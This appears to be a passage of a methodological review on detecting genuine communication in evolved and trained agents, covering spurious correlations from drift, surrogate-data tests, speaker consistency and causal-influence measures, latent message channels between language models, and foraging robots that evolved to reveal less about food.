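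Longer recordings don't reduce spurious correlations between random walks, which add a random step to their last position and have no fixed level to return to. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, used distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero only when two variables are independent. It averaged 0.50 between independent walks of 5,000 steps, about the same as for 50 steps, but 0.025 between the individual steps of the 5,000-step walks.

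More data can make false detections more frequent, because the threshold for significance falls as the number of trials rises. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false detections did not fall.

### Shared causes and pooled episodes

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, defines a correlation between two series as a relationship that holds across repeats of an experiment, rather than across moments within one recording. Chance correlations between drifting series don't meet this definition, because they are positive in some repeats and negative in others. A correlation from a shared cause can meet it, even though neither series affects the other.

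In evolved agents, many shared causes can make two recordings correlate when neither affects the other. One is time within an episode. If every episode starts from the same state, a slow hidden unit may climb each time as the food runs out, even though it would climb just as much without food. Low energy might both dim an agent's light and slow its wheels, so that the light predicts its speed. If food usually lies beside a wall, a unit that responds to the wall will correlate with food. Two agents that see the same lamp can have correlated hidden units even when nothing passes between them. A network layer that drives both an agent's signal and its movement can make one predict the other.

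Yule disliked attributing such correlations to "time", which he did not regard as a cause in itself. In a simulated agent, the analyst can usually name a more specific variable, such as the energy level, and check whether it affects both series.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also showed that the standard test can confuse closely related variables. They simulated neurons that encoded the probability of choosing an action, in a learner that never calculated action values. The test still classified 38 percent of these neurons as encoding the value of one action, because that probability rises and falls with the value the model assigns to the action.

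Combining episodes can also create a correlation that is absent within each one. In a made-up example, an agent goes through one episode with little food and one with plenty. In the first, a hidden unit and the agent's light each take the values 1 and 3, and all four combinations are equally common. In the second, they take the values 7 and 9, again in equally common combinations. The correlation is zero within each episode but 0.9 in the combined data, because both series were higher when there was more food. Subtracting each episode's average from both series removes the correlation.

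Pooling agents from different runs is even riskier because each run evolves its own network. The third hidden unit in one may be unrelated to the third hidden unit in another.

### Shuffling and shifting one series

A common way to judge a correlation between two recordings is to compare it with correlations computed using surrogate data, which are altered copies of a recording. The alteration should break any link between the two recordings but keep everything else that affects how strongly they correlate by chance.

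Shuffling individual time steps fails because it destroys the autocorrelation. The shuffled copies no longer drift as the real series do, so the real correlation looks exceptional even when it is accidental. Zhu and Xie prove that, for two independent random walks, the false-positive rate of this test approaches one as the walks get longer. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that shuffling trials only within each block still produced too many false detections.

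A circular shift moves one series forward in time and puts the part that runs off the end back at the start. This keeps most of the autocorrelation, but creates a sudden jump if the series ended at a different level from where it began. Harris found many false positives with this method, because the jump makes the shifted copy a worse predictor even when the two series are unrelated. A reviewer of a later paper, Shin, Jang and colleagues' *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, noted in the published comments that neighbouring shifts of a slow series are almost the same, so a thousand shifts may amount to only a few independent comparisons. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026) still applies the method to recordings from monkeys, with a separate random shift for each session when it pools them.

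Harris recommends a linear shift instead. The analyst takes the middle segment of one series and slides it along the other without wrapping around. With 19 shifts in each direction, the result is significant at the 5 percent level only if the original alignment gives a stronger association than any of the 38 shifted alignments. In Harris's simulations of ten drifting neurons over 200 trials, this test gave false positives in less than 3 percent of cases. It detected every genuine correlation with a variable that switched between two values, and 89 percent of those with a variable that changed continuously.

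The linear shift requires one series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not depend on when the recording starts. A hidden unit whose activity climbs from the same starting state in every episode is not stationary. If the unit eventually settles into fluctuations around a steady level, the experimenter could discard the early part of each episode.

Testing a decoder on held-out data can still produce false positives. When Harris held out random trials, unrelated neurons improved the predictions in all 1,000 simulations, because the training data included trials close to each held-out one. Holding out stretches of consecutive trials still gave false positives in 54 percent of simulations for the switching variable and 92 percent for the continuous one.

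### Swapping series between episodes

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron with action values from other sessions as well as its own. A neuron that encodes the animal's values should correlate more strongly with values from its own session than with values from sessions on other days. Both sets of values drift in the same way, so the comparison accounts for autocorrelation.

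With this control, the share of randomly drifting neurons that passed fell from 42 percent to the 10 percent expected by chance. In the rat basal ganglia, 32 percent of neurons had passed the standard test, with a stricter threshold, for encoding the values from the rats' own sessions. After the swap, only 3.6 percent passed, compared with about 2 percent expected by chance. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concluded that earlier studies had not established that the striatum has such neurons, but they did not rule them out.

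One reviewer objected that the swap missed about 70 percent of the genuine value neurons in the simulations. The standard test had already missed about 60 percent, so the swap accounts for only a small part of the loss.

Shin and colleagues replied in 2021 with a new analysis of their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They argued that swapping could be too strict when sessions resemble each other. In their rat experiments, the better option changed sides with every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials. Action values from two sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together, or to move in opposite directions if the sessions had started on different sides. A neuron that really encoded value would also correlate with action values from the wrong sessions, which would raise the threshold it had to pass.

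Even so, after the swap, more neurons than expected by chance encoded action values in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues also tried phase randomisation, which keeps the strength of a series' variation at each frequency but scrambles the timing. It gave about 5 percent false positives in their simulations, the expected rate, whereas Harris had found far too many. Harris's simulated neurons contained lasting changes in level, while those of Shin and colleagues kept returning to an average. Reviewers noted that the simulated neurons in an earlier draft matched the real ones only in their autocorrelation at a lag of one trial. Shin and colleagues replied that they had tried and failed to reproduce the full pattern, so it remains unclear how well the method works on real neurons.

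More recent evidence supports the existence of value signals. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) recorded 5,109 neurons in the striatum of mice. They compared their results with surrogate data that kept the drift and found that 20.2 percent of the neurons encoded action values. The share was lowest, at 13.6 percent, in the nucleus accumbens, which supplied most of the basal ganglia neurons in the 2018 analysis. That may partly explain why so few of those neurons passed the swap test. But models that learn without calculating action values fitted the mice's choices about equally well, so the neurons may encode something closely related to action values instead.

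Researchers can apply the same swap to evolved agents by pairing the hidden activity from one episode with the food, signals or actions from another. If food appears at the same times in every episode, the swap will hide a real food detector. If a noiseless agent repeats the same episode, swapping changes nothing. The control can also let a spurious correlation pass when episodes differ in something that affects both series, such as the total amount of food. In the pooling example above, swapping the two episodes would make the combined correlation negative, so the original 0.9 would look like evidence of a link. With many episodes, calculating the correlation within each one before combining the results would avoid this.

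Randomising the environment allows a better control, which Harris calls the pseudosession method. If the experimenter used a random rule to generate the food schedule, the same rule can generate hundreds of schedules that the agent never experienced. The analyst then checks whether the agent's hidden activity fits the real schedule better than the others. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) uses this method to test which neurons respond to the side where a stimulus appeared. The method does not work for variables that the agent itself influences, such as its position or the amount of food left after it has eaten, because no fixed random rule generated them.

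### Conditioning on a shared cause and counting episodes

When researchers suspect a shared cause, they can condition on it. If an agent's light and wheel speed both follow its energy level, their conditional mutual information given energy should be zero, apart from sampling error. This works only if they have measured the cause finely enough. Sorting energy into "high" and "low" would leave some of the correlation, because energy still varies within each half.

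Conditioning on the wrong variable can create a dependence. Two independent coin tosses, for example, become related once we know whether they match. Conditioning on an agent's survival carries the same risk. If agents can survive by finding food or by hiding well, the two abilities may look negatively related among survivors even if they are unrelated overall.

Conditioning also does not solve the problem of drift, and it splits an already small sample. With ten effective samples and five energy levels, only two remain at each level on average. Harris considers testing two series while accounting for a shared cause much harder than testing the two alone, because swapping one series between recordings also breaks its connection with that cause. Harris's approximate test compares recordings in pairs. It removes from a neuron's activity everything that the suspected cause in either recording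 can explain through a weighted sum, then checks whether the remainder correlates better with behaviour from the same recording than from the other. In a simulation, it is often simpler to hold the energy level constant and run the agent again.

An analyst can also calculate one correlation for each episode and treat the episodes as the sample. Accidental correlations between drifting series should be positive about as often as negative, so the probability that ten independent episodes would all give the same sign by chance is 2 in 1,024, however many steps each contained. This method needs no model of the drift, and a simulator can produce as many episodes as the analyst wants.

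The episodes must be independent, and they aren't if the agent carries its hidden state or remaining energy from one into the next. Counting episodes also doesn't protect against a trend that recurs in all of them. A unit whose activation rises as food runs out will correlate negatively with food in every episode. Comparing the unit with food from a different episode would reveal this problem, because the correlation would be just as strong. When the claim is about what tends to evolve, an analyst with 1,000 episodes from each of 20 runs should reduce each run to a single figure and compare the 20 figures.

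## Messages that predict the sender's actions but change nothing

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents whose messages predicted the sender's next actions but had almost no effect on other agents. They introduced the term positive signalling for messages that predict the sender's behaviour, and positive listening for messages that change the receiver's. They also reviewed how other researchers had measured communication between trained agents, and found that most of the measures tested only signalling. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, not evolved, but the same tests work on any agent with a signal channel.

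### A game with an optional channel

Two agents play a matrix game, in which each chooses an action and a table gives both agents' rewards for every combination of actions. Both agents can see both sets of rewards, and their interests overlap only in part. Before they act, one agent sends a symbol, the other sees it and sends one back, and then both act at the same time. The symbols have no direct effect on the rewards. In the smallest version, each agent has two actions and four symbols to choose from. Larger versions have four actions with six symbols, and eight actions with ten symbols.

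When the rewards were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. Lowe and colleagues then drew new rewards at random for each round. This made the other agent's choice harder to predict, so a message about it should have been more useful. The agents now seemed to announce their actions, and in one pair the researchers examined closely, an agent's symbol clearly indicated what it would do next.

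To put a number on this, the researchers used speaker consistency, which Natasha Jaques and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

$$SC = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Here $p(a,m)$ is the share of rounds in which the agent sends symbol $m$ and then takes action $a$. In the 2×2 games, the average score over ten training runs was 0.202 nats, or about 0.29 bits. If both actions are equally common, a two-symbol message with this much information would let an observer predict the action correctly about 80 percent of the time. Agents that sent random symbols scored 0.001 in a similar comparison.

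### Asking what the receiver would have done

Speaker consistency does not involve the receiver at all. Lowe and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), of which Jaques and colleagues had developed a variant at the same time. The calculation for one direction of communication goes as follows:

1. Generate a game with new rewards, and read off from the sender's network how likely it is to send each symbol in that game.
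2. Give the receiver each possible symbol in turn, keep the game the same, and read off the probabilities of its actions.
3. Calculate the mutual information between symbol and action within that one game.
4. Repeat for many games and take the average.

For $T$ games, this gives

$$CIC = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{g=1}^{T}\sum_{a,m} p_g(m)\,p_g(a\mid m)\,\ln\frac{p_g(a\mid m)}{p_g(a)}$$

where $p_g(m)$ is the sender's probability of sending $m$ in game $g$, $p_g(a \mid m)$ is the receiver's probability of taking action $a$ when the experimenter gives it $m$, and $p_g(a)$ is the average of those action probabilities, weighted by $p_g(m)$.

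In 89.3 percent of 1,000 test games with two actions each, the causal influence of communication (CIC) was within 2 percent of its minimum. The share rose to 97.9 percent with four actions and 99.9 percent with eight. So the message hardly ever affected what the other agent did.

The formula gives zero when the symbol makes no difference, because $p_g(a \mid m)$ then equals $p_g(a)$. But the minimum values in the paper are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for 4, 6 and 10 symbols, which are the natural logarithms of those numbers. The calculation seems to have added a constant of $\ln M$ for $M$ symbols. "Within 2 percent" therefore means within 0.028 of the minimum in the 2×2 games, or about 4 percent of the most that a message could reveal about a choice between two actions ($\ln 2$, or 0.693).

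The average CIC in these games was 1.408, which is 0.022 above the minimum. If the constant was the same in every game and the 89.3 percent contributed nothing to this excess, the remaining tenth would have averaged about 0.2 above the minimum. The messages may therefore have mattered in a few of the smallest games. In games with eight actions, the average equalled the minimum to three decimal places.

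CIC needs a change for use with evolved agents because it weights each symbol by how likely the sender is to use it in a given situation. A controller without noise always sends the same symbol in the same situation, so that symbol gets all the weight, and CIC is zero even if the receiver would react strongly to a different one. Giving all symbols equal weight solves this, but the result then describes how the receiver could respond, including to symbols it would never get in that situation.

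### Why the messages matched the actions

Lowe and colleagues trained new agents under altered conditions to find out where the speaker consistency came from.

| Training condition | Speaker consistency, 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers get random symbols instead of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Nothing trains the choice of message | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
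| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The second row rules out communication as the cause. Throughout training, each agent received symbols unrelated to the ones its partner had sent, so no message could have affected anyone's reward. Messages still predicted their senders' actions as well as they did under normal communication, and the average reward in the 2×2 games was almost the same (1.42, against 1.43 with normal messages).

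The other two rows suggest that the network's layout is the cause. In the normal agents, the message and the action are two outputs of the same hidden layer. To choose the right action by a weighted sum of hidden units, the network has to produce clearly different patterns of hidden activity for games that call for different actions. The message output is also based on a weighted sum of these units, so even with untrained weights it will tend to favour different symbols for the different patterns. Plots of the hidden activity showed that games separated by action in the shared layer, but not in the last layer of a network that produced only messages.

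The messages that the receivers ignored added little information about the sender's action. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks, called probes, to predict an agent's action from what its opponent saw. The probes did about as well without the message as with it, because the opponent could already see both sets of rewards, and these revealed as much about the action.

The results were similar when the agents remembered the last five rounds and learned by a different algorithm. In 2×2 games, these agents' speaker consistency was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with random symbols and 0.016 with separate networks.

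### Shared layers in evolved controllers

This explanation doesn't require gradient descent. A controller that moves differently in different situations must have internal states that differ between those situations, and if the signal is computed from the same units, it can reflect that difference. When no agent responds to the signal, selection doesn't act on the signal's output weights, so they resemble the untrained ones in the third row of the table.

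Cangelosi and Parisi, in *The Emergence of a "Language" in an Evolving Population of Neural Networks*, had seen this in evolved agents two decades earlier. Their agents searched a grid for mushrooms, gaining 10 units of energy for each edible one and losing 11 for each poisonous one. The 20 agents with the most energy out of 100 became parents. Each agent's network had five hidden units, which fed two movement outputs and three signal outputs. In one condition, the experimenters discarded every signal and held the agents' signal inputs constant, so signalling could not affect fitness.

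In the population that Cangelosi and Parisi plotted, the discarded signals nonetheless began to distinguish edible from poisonous mushrooms after about 450 generations, just as the agents' energy rose sharply. They attribute both changes to hidden units that had become better at separating the two kinds of mushroom. Around generation 950, the signals got worse for a time but the agents' energy did not fall, probably because random mutations had altered weights that affected only the signals.

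This is direct evidence that the effect occurs under evolution, but an evolved signal may not predict its sender's actions. In a Markov Brain, separate gates can drive the signal and the wheels from different units. An output that the simulator rounds to 0 or 1 may also stay on one side of the threshold for the agent's whole life, and a constant signal has a speaker consistency of zero. Lowe and colleagues made constant signals less likely by giving their agents a small bonus for varied messages, but fitness formulas usually have no such bonus. An unused signal also drifts, so its speaker consistency may be high in one generation and low in another.

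To estimate how much speaker consistency a particular controller would show without selection on its signals, an experimenter can pass its recorded hidden activity through a thousand random sets of signal weights and calculate the consistency for each. If the evolved signal's consistency falls inside this range, it is no evidence that selection shaped the signal. A value above the range would suggest that selection did, but wouldn't show that any receiver responds to the signal.

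An accidental correlation can also be the beginning of communication. In another of Cangelosi and Parisi's conditions, agents could see a distant mushroom's direction but not its kind. Another agent, chosen at random from the population, could see the kind and sent the first agent a signal. Senders gained nothing from being informative, but the populations still evolved one signal for edible mushrooms and another for poisonous ones. They ended with over 250 units of energy on average, against a little over 150 without signals. Mirolli and Parisi (2008), in *How producer biases can favor the evolution of communication*, found a similar effect in evolved food calls. They suggest it could explain how signalling starts before there are any listeners, because agents have to sort their experiences into useful categories anyway and their signals reflect the sorting. This fits with Blythe and Scott-Phillips's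 simulation, where communication evolved from a population that lit up at food but never followed a light.

### How averaging hides real listening

One could try to detect listening from a log alone by calculating the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action, a measure Jaques and colleagues called instantaneous coordination. The formula is the same as for speaker consistency, except that $a$ is the receiver's action.

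Instantaneous coordination can miss listening completely. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a sender that always truthfully announces its action and a receiver that always chooses the best reply. The best reply depends on the rewards, which change at random. Over many games, each message is therefore followed by each reply equally often, and instantaneous coordination is zero on average.

The same thing could easily happen with agents that move. Suppose a sender signals whether cover lies to the north or to the south, and the receiver turns towards it:

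| Receiver is facing | Signal | Receiver turns |
|---|---|---|
| East | North | Left |
| East | South | Right |
| West | North | Right |
| West | South | Left |

If the four cases are equally common, each signal leads to a left turn half the time, so the mutual information between signal and turn is zero. If we consider only receivers facing east, or only those facing west, the mutual information is 1 bit. This is the XOR pattern again. CIC avoids the problem because it compares the symbols within each situation before averaging across situations.

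An evolved agent's situation includes its memory, so the experimenter has to hold the hidden state fixed as well as the sensors. In a simulator, this means saving everything at one moment, making a copy for each possible symbol, and running each copy forward. The one-step CIC would miss a symbol that alters a slow hidden unit now but changes the agent's path only much later. Lowe and colleagues suggest following the agents for longer and trying only a sample of messages to limit the computation.

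The log can also look like evidence of listening when there is none. A shared cause, such as food that both agents can see, may raise instantaneous coordination above zero, so Lowe and colleagues are too generous in treating a value above zero as sufficient proof of listening.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) uses a measure of this type on language models that exchange numbers while playing games. It calculates the mutual information between the receiver's action and the most frequent symbol in the message, then compares this with the values it gets after reassigning whole streams of messages between runs. Like swapping series between episodes, this guards against accidental correlations but doesn't rule out a shared cause. The study also found that random numbers left decisions unchanged, but receivers that ignored every message would produce the same result.

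### Silence as an unfamiliar input

Switching the channel off to test whether the receiver uses the messages can mislead, because the receiver's network developed with messages arriving and may never have had to act without them. Lowe and colleagues warn that setting messages to zero can make a network fail even if the messages contained no useful information.

Knockouts of hidden units have the same problem, since fixing a constant unit at an unusual value can ruin a network's performance. An evolved agent might have adapted to a tone that is on most of the time but carries no information. If the experimenter switches the tone off, the agent may stop moving.

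*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) defines positive listening by comparing the receiver's behaviour after a message with its behaviour after silence. The tone would pass this test. Cope and Schoots therefore add a stricter one, "positive listening with sensitivity", which requires the receiver to behave differently than it would have after some minimum number of other messages.

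In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two agents that had to reach two different goals on a 6×6 grid. Each agent could send the other a 0 or a 1 at every step. To test the channel, the researchers replaced every message with 0 after training. The success rate fell from 89.4 to 88.6 percent when agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.89 to 30.26 percent when they could see only nearby cells. The researchers conclude that this "confirms the messages are actively used".

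The drops are too small to be strong evidence. For a difference of 0.8 points to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, each condition would need about 12,000 independent episodes, and the larger difference would need about 6,000. Even a reliable drop would be ambiguous, because the receivers had met the symbol 0 before, but not in every situation. A 0 might have confused them or given them false information where a 1 would normally have arrived.

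Hill and colleagues also found that one agent moved up in 13.54 percent of steps after receiving a 0 and in 4.53 percent after receiving a 1. They interpret this as influence, but both agents could see the whole grid, so its layout could have affected the message and the movement separately. Heavy use of the channel is also less likely because the same training method did not produce a working policy when each agent could see only its partner's goal and the two had to exchange information to succeed.

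Lowe and colleagues recommend training one group of agents with the channel and another without it from the start, so that neither group receives unfamiliar input. In Hill and colleagues' 10×10 grid, agents with the one-bit channel succeeded 30.8 percent of the time, and agents trained without one never succeeded. But Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that the extra inputs and weights of a channel may help agents learn even if they never communicate through it. A fairer comparison would keep the channel and scramble its messages throughout training or evolution, as in the second row of Lowe and colleagues' table.

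### Putting another real message in its place

For a finished agent, the experimenter can replace each message with a real one from another episode, so that the receiver gets the sort of input it is used to but with the wrong content. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement matters. It studies language models that pass each other internal activations instead of text. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every word in a key-value cache. A system named LatentMAS places the sender's cache in front of the receiver's own.

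On multiple-choice questions from medical exams, the receiver scored as follows:

| What the receiver got | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sender's cache for this question | 75.2% |
| The sender's cache for another question | 74.8% |
| A cache of the same size filled with zeros | about 60.5% |
| Random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real cache | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues shuffled the caches within each batch so that every question got a cache from a different question. The first two rows therefore used the same set of caches and differed only in the pairing. The receiver did almost as well with a cache about a different question as with the matching one. An experimenter who tried only zeros would miss this and conclude that communication added nearly 15 points, and one who tried only random numbers would conclude that the receiver couldn't manage without it.

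A result like this could mean that the receiver can't read the cache or that it doesn't need to. Cheng and colleagues separated these explanations with a task that the receiver could not solve alone. The sender saw four invented names, each paired with an invented code word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given code word. With the right cache, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache from a sender that had seen an irrelevant list, it got 24 percent right, about what it would get by guessing among four options. So the receiver could read the cache, and it probably gained little on the exam questions because it could work out the answers itself. Lowe and colleagues' receivers were in a similar position because they could see both sets of rewards.

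A receiver may need the sender's information and still not get it if the channel doesn't work. In a system called C2C, a trained network translates one model's cache for another. On the same name-matching task, the receiver scored 23 percent with the right cache, 23 percent with a cache from another list and 6 percent with zeros. Comparing only the right cache with zeros would suggest a benefit of 17 points, but the tests detected no transfer of the names.

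Messages from other episodes can mislead. In the name-matching task with LatentMAS, caches from another list reduced the score to 11 percent, well below guessing, and about 64 percent of the answers matched the correct option for the other list. The difference in scores between right and wrong messages therefore includes the harm done by the wrong ones.

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of this sort in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. Their models write an answer by repeatedly revising a partly blank text, and the researchers trained an add-on that lets one model send a few vectors to another as they write. On science questions that combined two facts, with one fact given to each model, the receiver got 72.6 percent right with no message, 80.8 percent with the right message and 46.8 percent with a message about another question. The 34-point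 gap between right and wrong messages shows that the receiver used the content, but the right message improved accuracy by only 8.2 points over no message.

Gazzaev and colleagues also changed a single fact on the sender's side and left the receiver's information alone. In a simpler look-up task, the receiver then changed its answer in 89.4 percent of cases and chose the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9 percent. This is stronger evidence than a drop in score, because a confused receiver could also score lower but would rarely choose the one answer that the altered message implied. It still doesn't show how the vectors encode the fact. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) swaps symbols between reinforcement-learning agents while keeping the receiver's situation fixed. It likewise limits its conclusion to a symbol's effect within that game and doesn't claim that the symbol has a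 meaning people could interpret.

For evolved agents, the replacement message should come from an episode in which the sender was in a different situation, because swapping one warning for an identical one would have no effect even on a receiver that uses the messages.

### An audit of messages between language models

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, July 2026) audited the same LatentMAS system a month before Cheng and colleagues published their work. Zhang and Emu gave the receiver either no message, the sender's message about the current problem, the sender's message about another problem, or a message that the receiver had produced itself. The last two settings separate effects that would be mixed together if communication were only compared with silence.

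On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, messages seemed to make almost no difference to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy with the sender's message was 1.00 percentage point lower than with none. But this small figure is the sum of two larger ones:

$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17$$

A message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points. Replacing it with a message about the right problem raised accuracy by 5.17 points. Both 95 percent confidence intervals exclude zero. So the receiver responded to the messages' content, even though the channel as a whole did not benefit it.

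Zhang and Emu describe the first figure as the effect of a message without content from the problem at hand, and the second as the value of that content. But a message about another problem may do harm partly because it brings in the wrong numbers, as the wrong lists did in Cheng and colleagues' task. Some of the −6.17 would then be due to wrong content, and some of the +5.17 would come from removing it. Testing a message from a sender that had read something harmless and irrelevant would help separate the effect of wrong content from the effect of lacking relevant content.

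The size of the effect is also uncertain. The audit used 100 problems with three runs each. Cheng and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark with 500 problems and five runs, and found that the right message was only 1.52 points better than a wrong one. Their problems came from the benchmark's training set, which the model may have seen before, so it may have needed less help. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Zhang and Emu's estimates changed direction, to +3.96 for a message about another problem and −2.29 for the specific content, whereas Cheng and colleagues found no difference between right and wrong messages.

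Giving the receiver its own message tests whether the useful content had to come from another agent. The receiver used as much computation to produce this message as the sender would have, then got it back through the same channel. The table gives accuracy in percentage points relative to no message, calculated from Zhang and Emu's comparisons. MATH-500 is a set of harder, competition-level problems.

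| Message | GSM8K, 4-billion model | MATH-500, 4-billion model | MATH-500, 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's, about another problem | −6.17 | +8.33 | +8.13 |
| Sender's, about this problem | −1.00 | +15.00 | +10.00 |
| Receiver's own, about this problem | +1.00 | +8.33 | 0.00 |

On GSM8K, the receiver did 2 points better with its own message than with the sender's, a difference that could be due to chance. The messages contained something useful about the problem, but there is no sign that a second agent was needed to supply it. With the larger model on MATH-500, the receiver did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 20, but most of this advantage remained when the sender's message was about another problem. The second agent contributed something, but the audit does not identify what. This result comes from a single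 run on only 40 problems, so the 10-point difference amounts to four problems.

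## Foraging robots whose lights revealed food by accident

The agents in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games sent messages that matched their own actions but hardly affected other agents' actions. Conversely, robots can respond to each other's lights even when no light depends on what its owner has sensed. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, found this in simulated robots that competed for food. The lights revealed where the food was only because robots gathered there, and the robots then evolved to reveal less.

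### The foraging task

Groups of ten robots searched a 3-by-3-metre arena for a minute at a time. The arena contained food and poison, which glowed the same red. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under either one. Each robot had a 360-degree camera and a ring that could light up blue. At each of the 1,200 time steps, a robot gained a point if it was on the food's disc and lost one if it was on the poison's.

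Emitting light carried no direct penalty, but it attracted other robots that competed for the food. At most eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away from the food.

The controllers were simpler than a CTRNN. Eleven inputs connected directly to three outputs, two for the robot's tracks and one for its light. Evolution set the 33 connection weights. Each population had 1,000 robots, divided into 100 groups of unrelated robots. The best 200 robots became parents, whichever group they came from. Mitri and colleagues did 20 runs of 500 generations.

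### Why random lights point to food

In one experiment, the robots could not control their lights, which came on at random half the time. A robot's light was therefore independent of its location and of what it did next, so its speaker consistency would have been zero. But the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, so in every generation after the second, blue light was significantly more intense near the food than in the rest of the arena.

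A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let $n$ be the number of robots in an area, $s$ the share of time each has its light on, and $a$ the area's share of the arena. The density of light at the food ($f$) relative to elsewhere ($e$) is

$$\frac{n_f\,s_f/a_f}{n_e\,s_e/a_e}$$

The food's disc covers 2.4 percent of the arena, and 95.3 percent lies outside both discs. If five robots are at the food and five are outside both discs, and all ten light up equally often, then light is about 40 times as dense at the food as outside the discs. To even out the density, the robots at the food would have to light up about one-fortieth as often as the others.

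To measure what a searching robot could learn from the lights, Mitri and colleagues divided its view into quarters and ranked them from most to least blue light. They then calculated the share of time steps in which the food lay in the quarter of each rank. If $H$ is the entropy of these four shares and $H_{\max}$ is its value when all four are equal, their information index is

$$I = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

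The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the quarter of the same rank. It would also be 1 if the food were always in the quarter with the least blue light, so it measures how reliably the light indicates where the food is, not whether robots should approach the light.

To measure attraction, the researchers placed a robot near a stationary one with its light on and recorded the first robot's position ten time steps later. The score is the share of tests in which the robot moved closer minus the share in which it moved away. Robots were significantly attracted to blue light after generation 9, with an average score of 0.2 over the rest of the run.

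This is positive listening, since the robots evolved to move towards a light that the experimenters supplied. The light was a cue rather than a signal in the strict sense, because its emission was fixed and could not evolve to affect other robots.

Two studies from 2026 help show when such a cue is worth following. *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) describes agents that can see each other, and whether another agent has been rewarded, but never the targets they are looking for. They learned by reinforcement learning rather than evolving. Once they could see far enough, their foraging efficiency jumped above that of a lone agent that sees nothing. They had no signal to send, so all the benefit came from cues.

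In *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026) gave each evolved forager a beacon whose brightness reflected its energy. The agents could not control the beacon, so it was a cue by design. Across 20,000 runs, populations reached the target fitness most often when agents sensed only food and poison items, less often when they also sensed the brightest beacon nearby, and hardly ever when they sensed other agents but no items. None of a further 50 runs of 1,000 generations reached the target when agents sensed other agents but no items.

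Charterton and colleagues attribute this to an easy alternative, since some random networks in the first generation already succeeded by connecting the position of the nearest item directly to the movement outputs. Another likely reason is that an item vanished as soon as an agent touched it, so a bright beacon showed that an agent had eaten but didn't mean there was food left nearby. In the robots' arena, by contrast, the food never ran out and successful robots stayed beside it. The researchers suggest trying clustered food and items that take longer to eat.

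### How the robots came to reveal less

In the main experiment, the robots' use of their lights could evolve. The averages over the 20 runs changed as follows:

| Generation | Change |
|---|---|
| First 3 | Robots light up about half the time, wherever they are |
| 16 | Information about food peaks at 0.12 |
| After 22 | Information stays below its level in the random-light experiment |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light stops rising, then falls until about generation 200 |
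| After 52 | Robots light up less often near food than near poison |

An index of 0.12 is a modest amount of information. If the other three quarters were equally likely, the food would lie in the brightest quarter about 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. This was still enough to draw crowds, which gave an advantage to robots that lit up less at the food.

The order of events fits this explanation. Information rose as the robots got better at finding food, then attraction rose, and information fell before attraction did. The random-light experiment serves as a control because its robots couldn't suppress their lights, and in that experiment attraction kept rising.

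### Why some light remained

Suppression was never complete, and robots remained attracted to blue light until the end, with an average score of 0.06 from generation 36 onwards. Mitri and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. As the lights reveal less, robots respond to them less, so a robot that lights up at the food attracts fewer rivals and loses less by it. Selection against lighting up weakens until it only balances the mutations that switch lights back on.

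To test this, the researchers measured selection against lighting up at the food by how strongly that behavior was associated with a low score in each generation. Selection was stronger in generations when robots were more attracted to blue light, as the explanation predicts, but the correlation between the two averaged only 0.13 and was significant in just 11 of the 20 runs.

They also reduced the rates of mutation and recombination 100-fold after generation 250. Robots then had their lights on 8 percent of the time near food, down from 12 percent, which suggests that mutation had been maintaining some of the light. But the lights remained just as informative about food, and robots were still as attracted to them. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food, and the larger crowd made up for each robot being lit less often. Crowding can therefore keep a signal informative even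 when each agent signals less.

Robots varied widely around these averages. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent never lit up near food, while 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. About a third were repelled by blue light, and another 36.1 percent were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. This variation is consistent with weak selection, which removes unusual behaviour slowly. An analyst who recorded a single group could easily mistake its habits for those of the population.

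### Relatives and rivals

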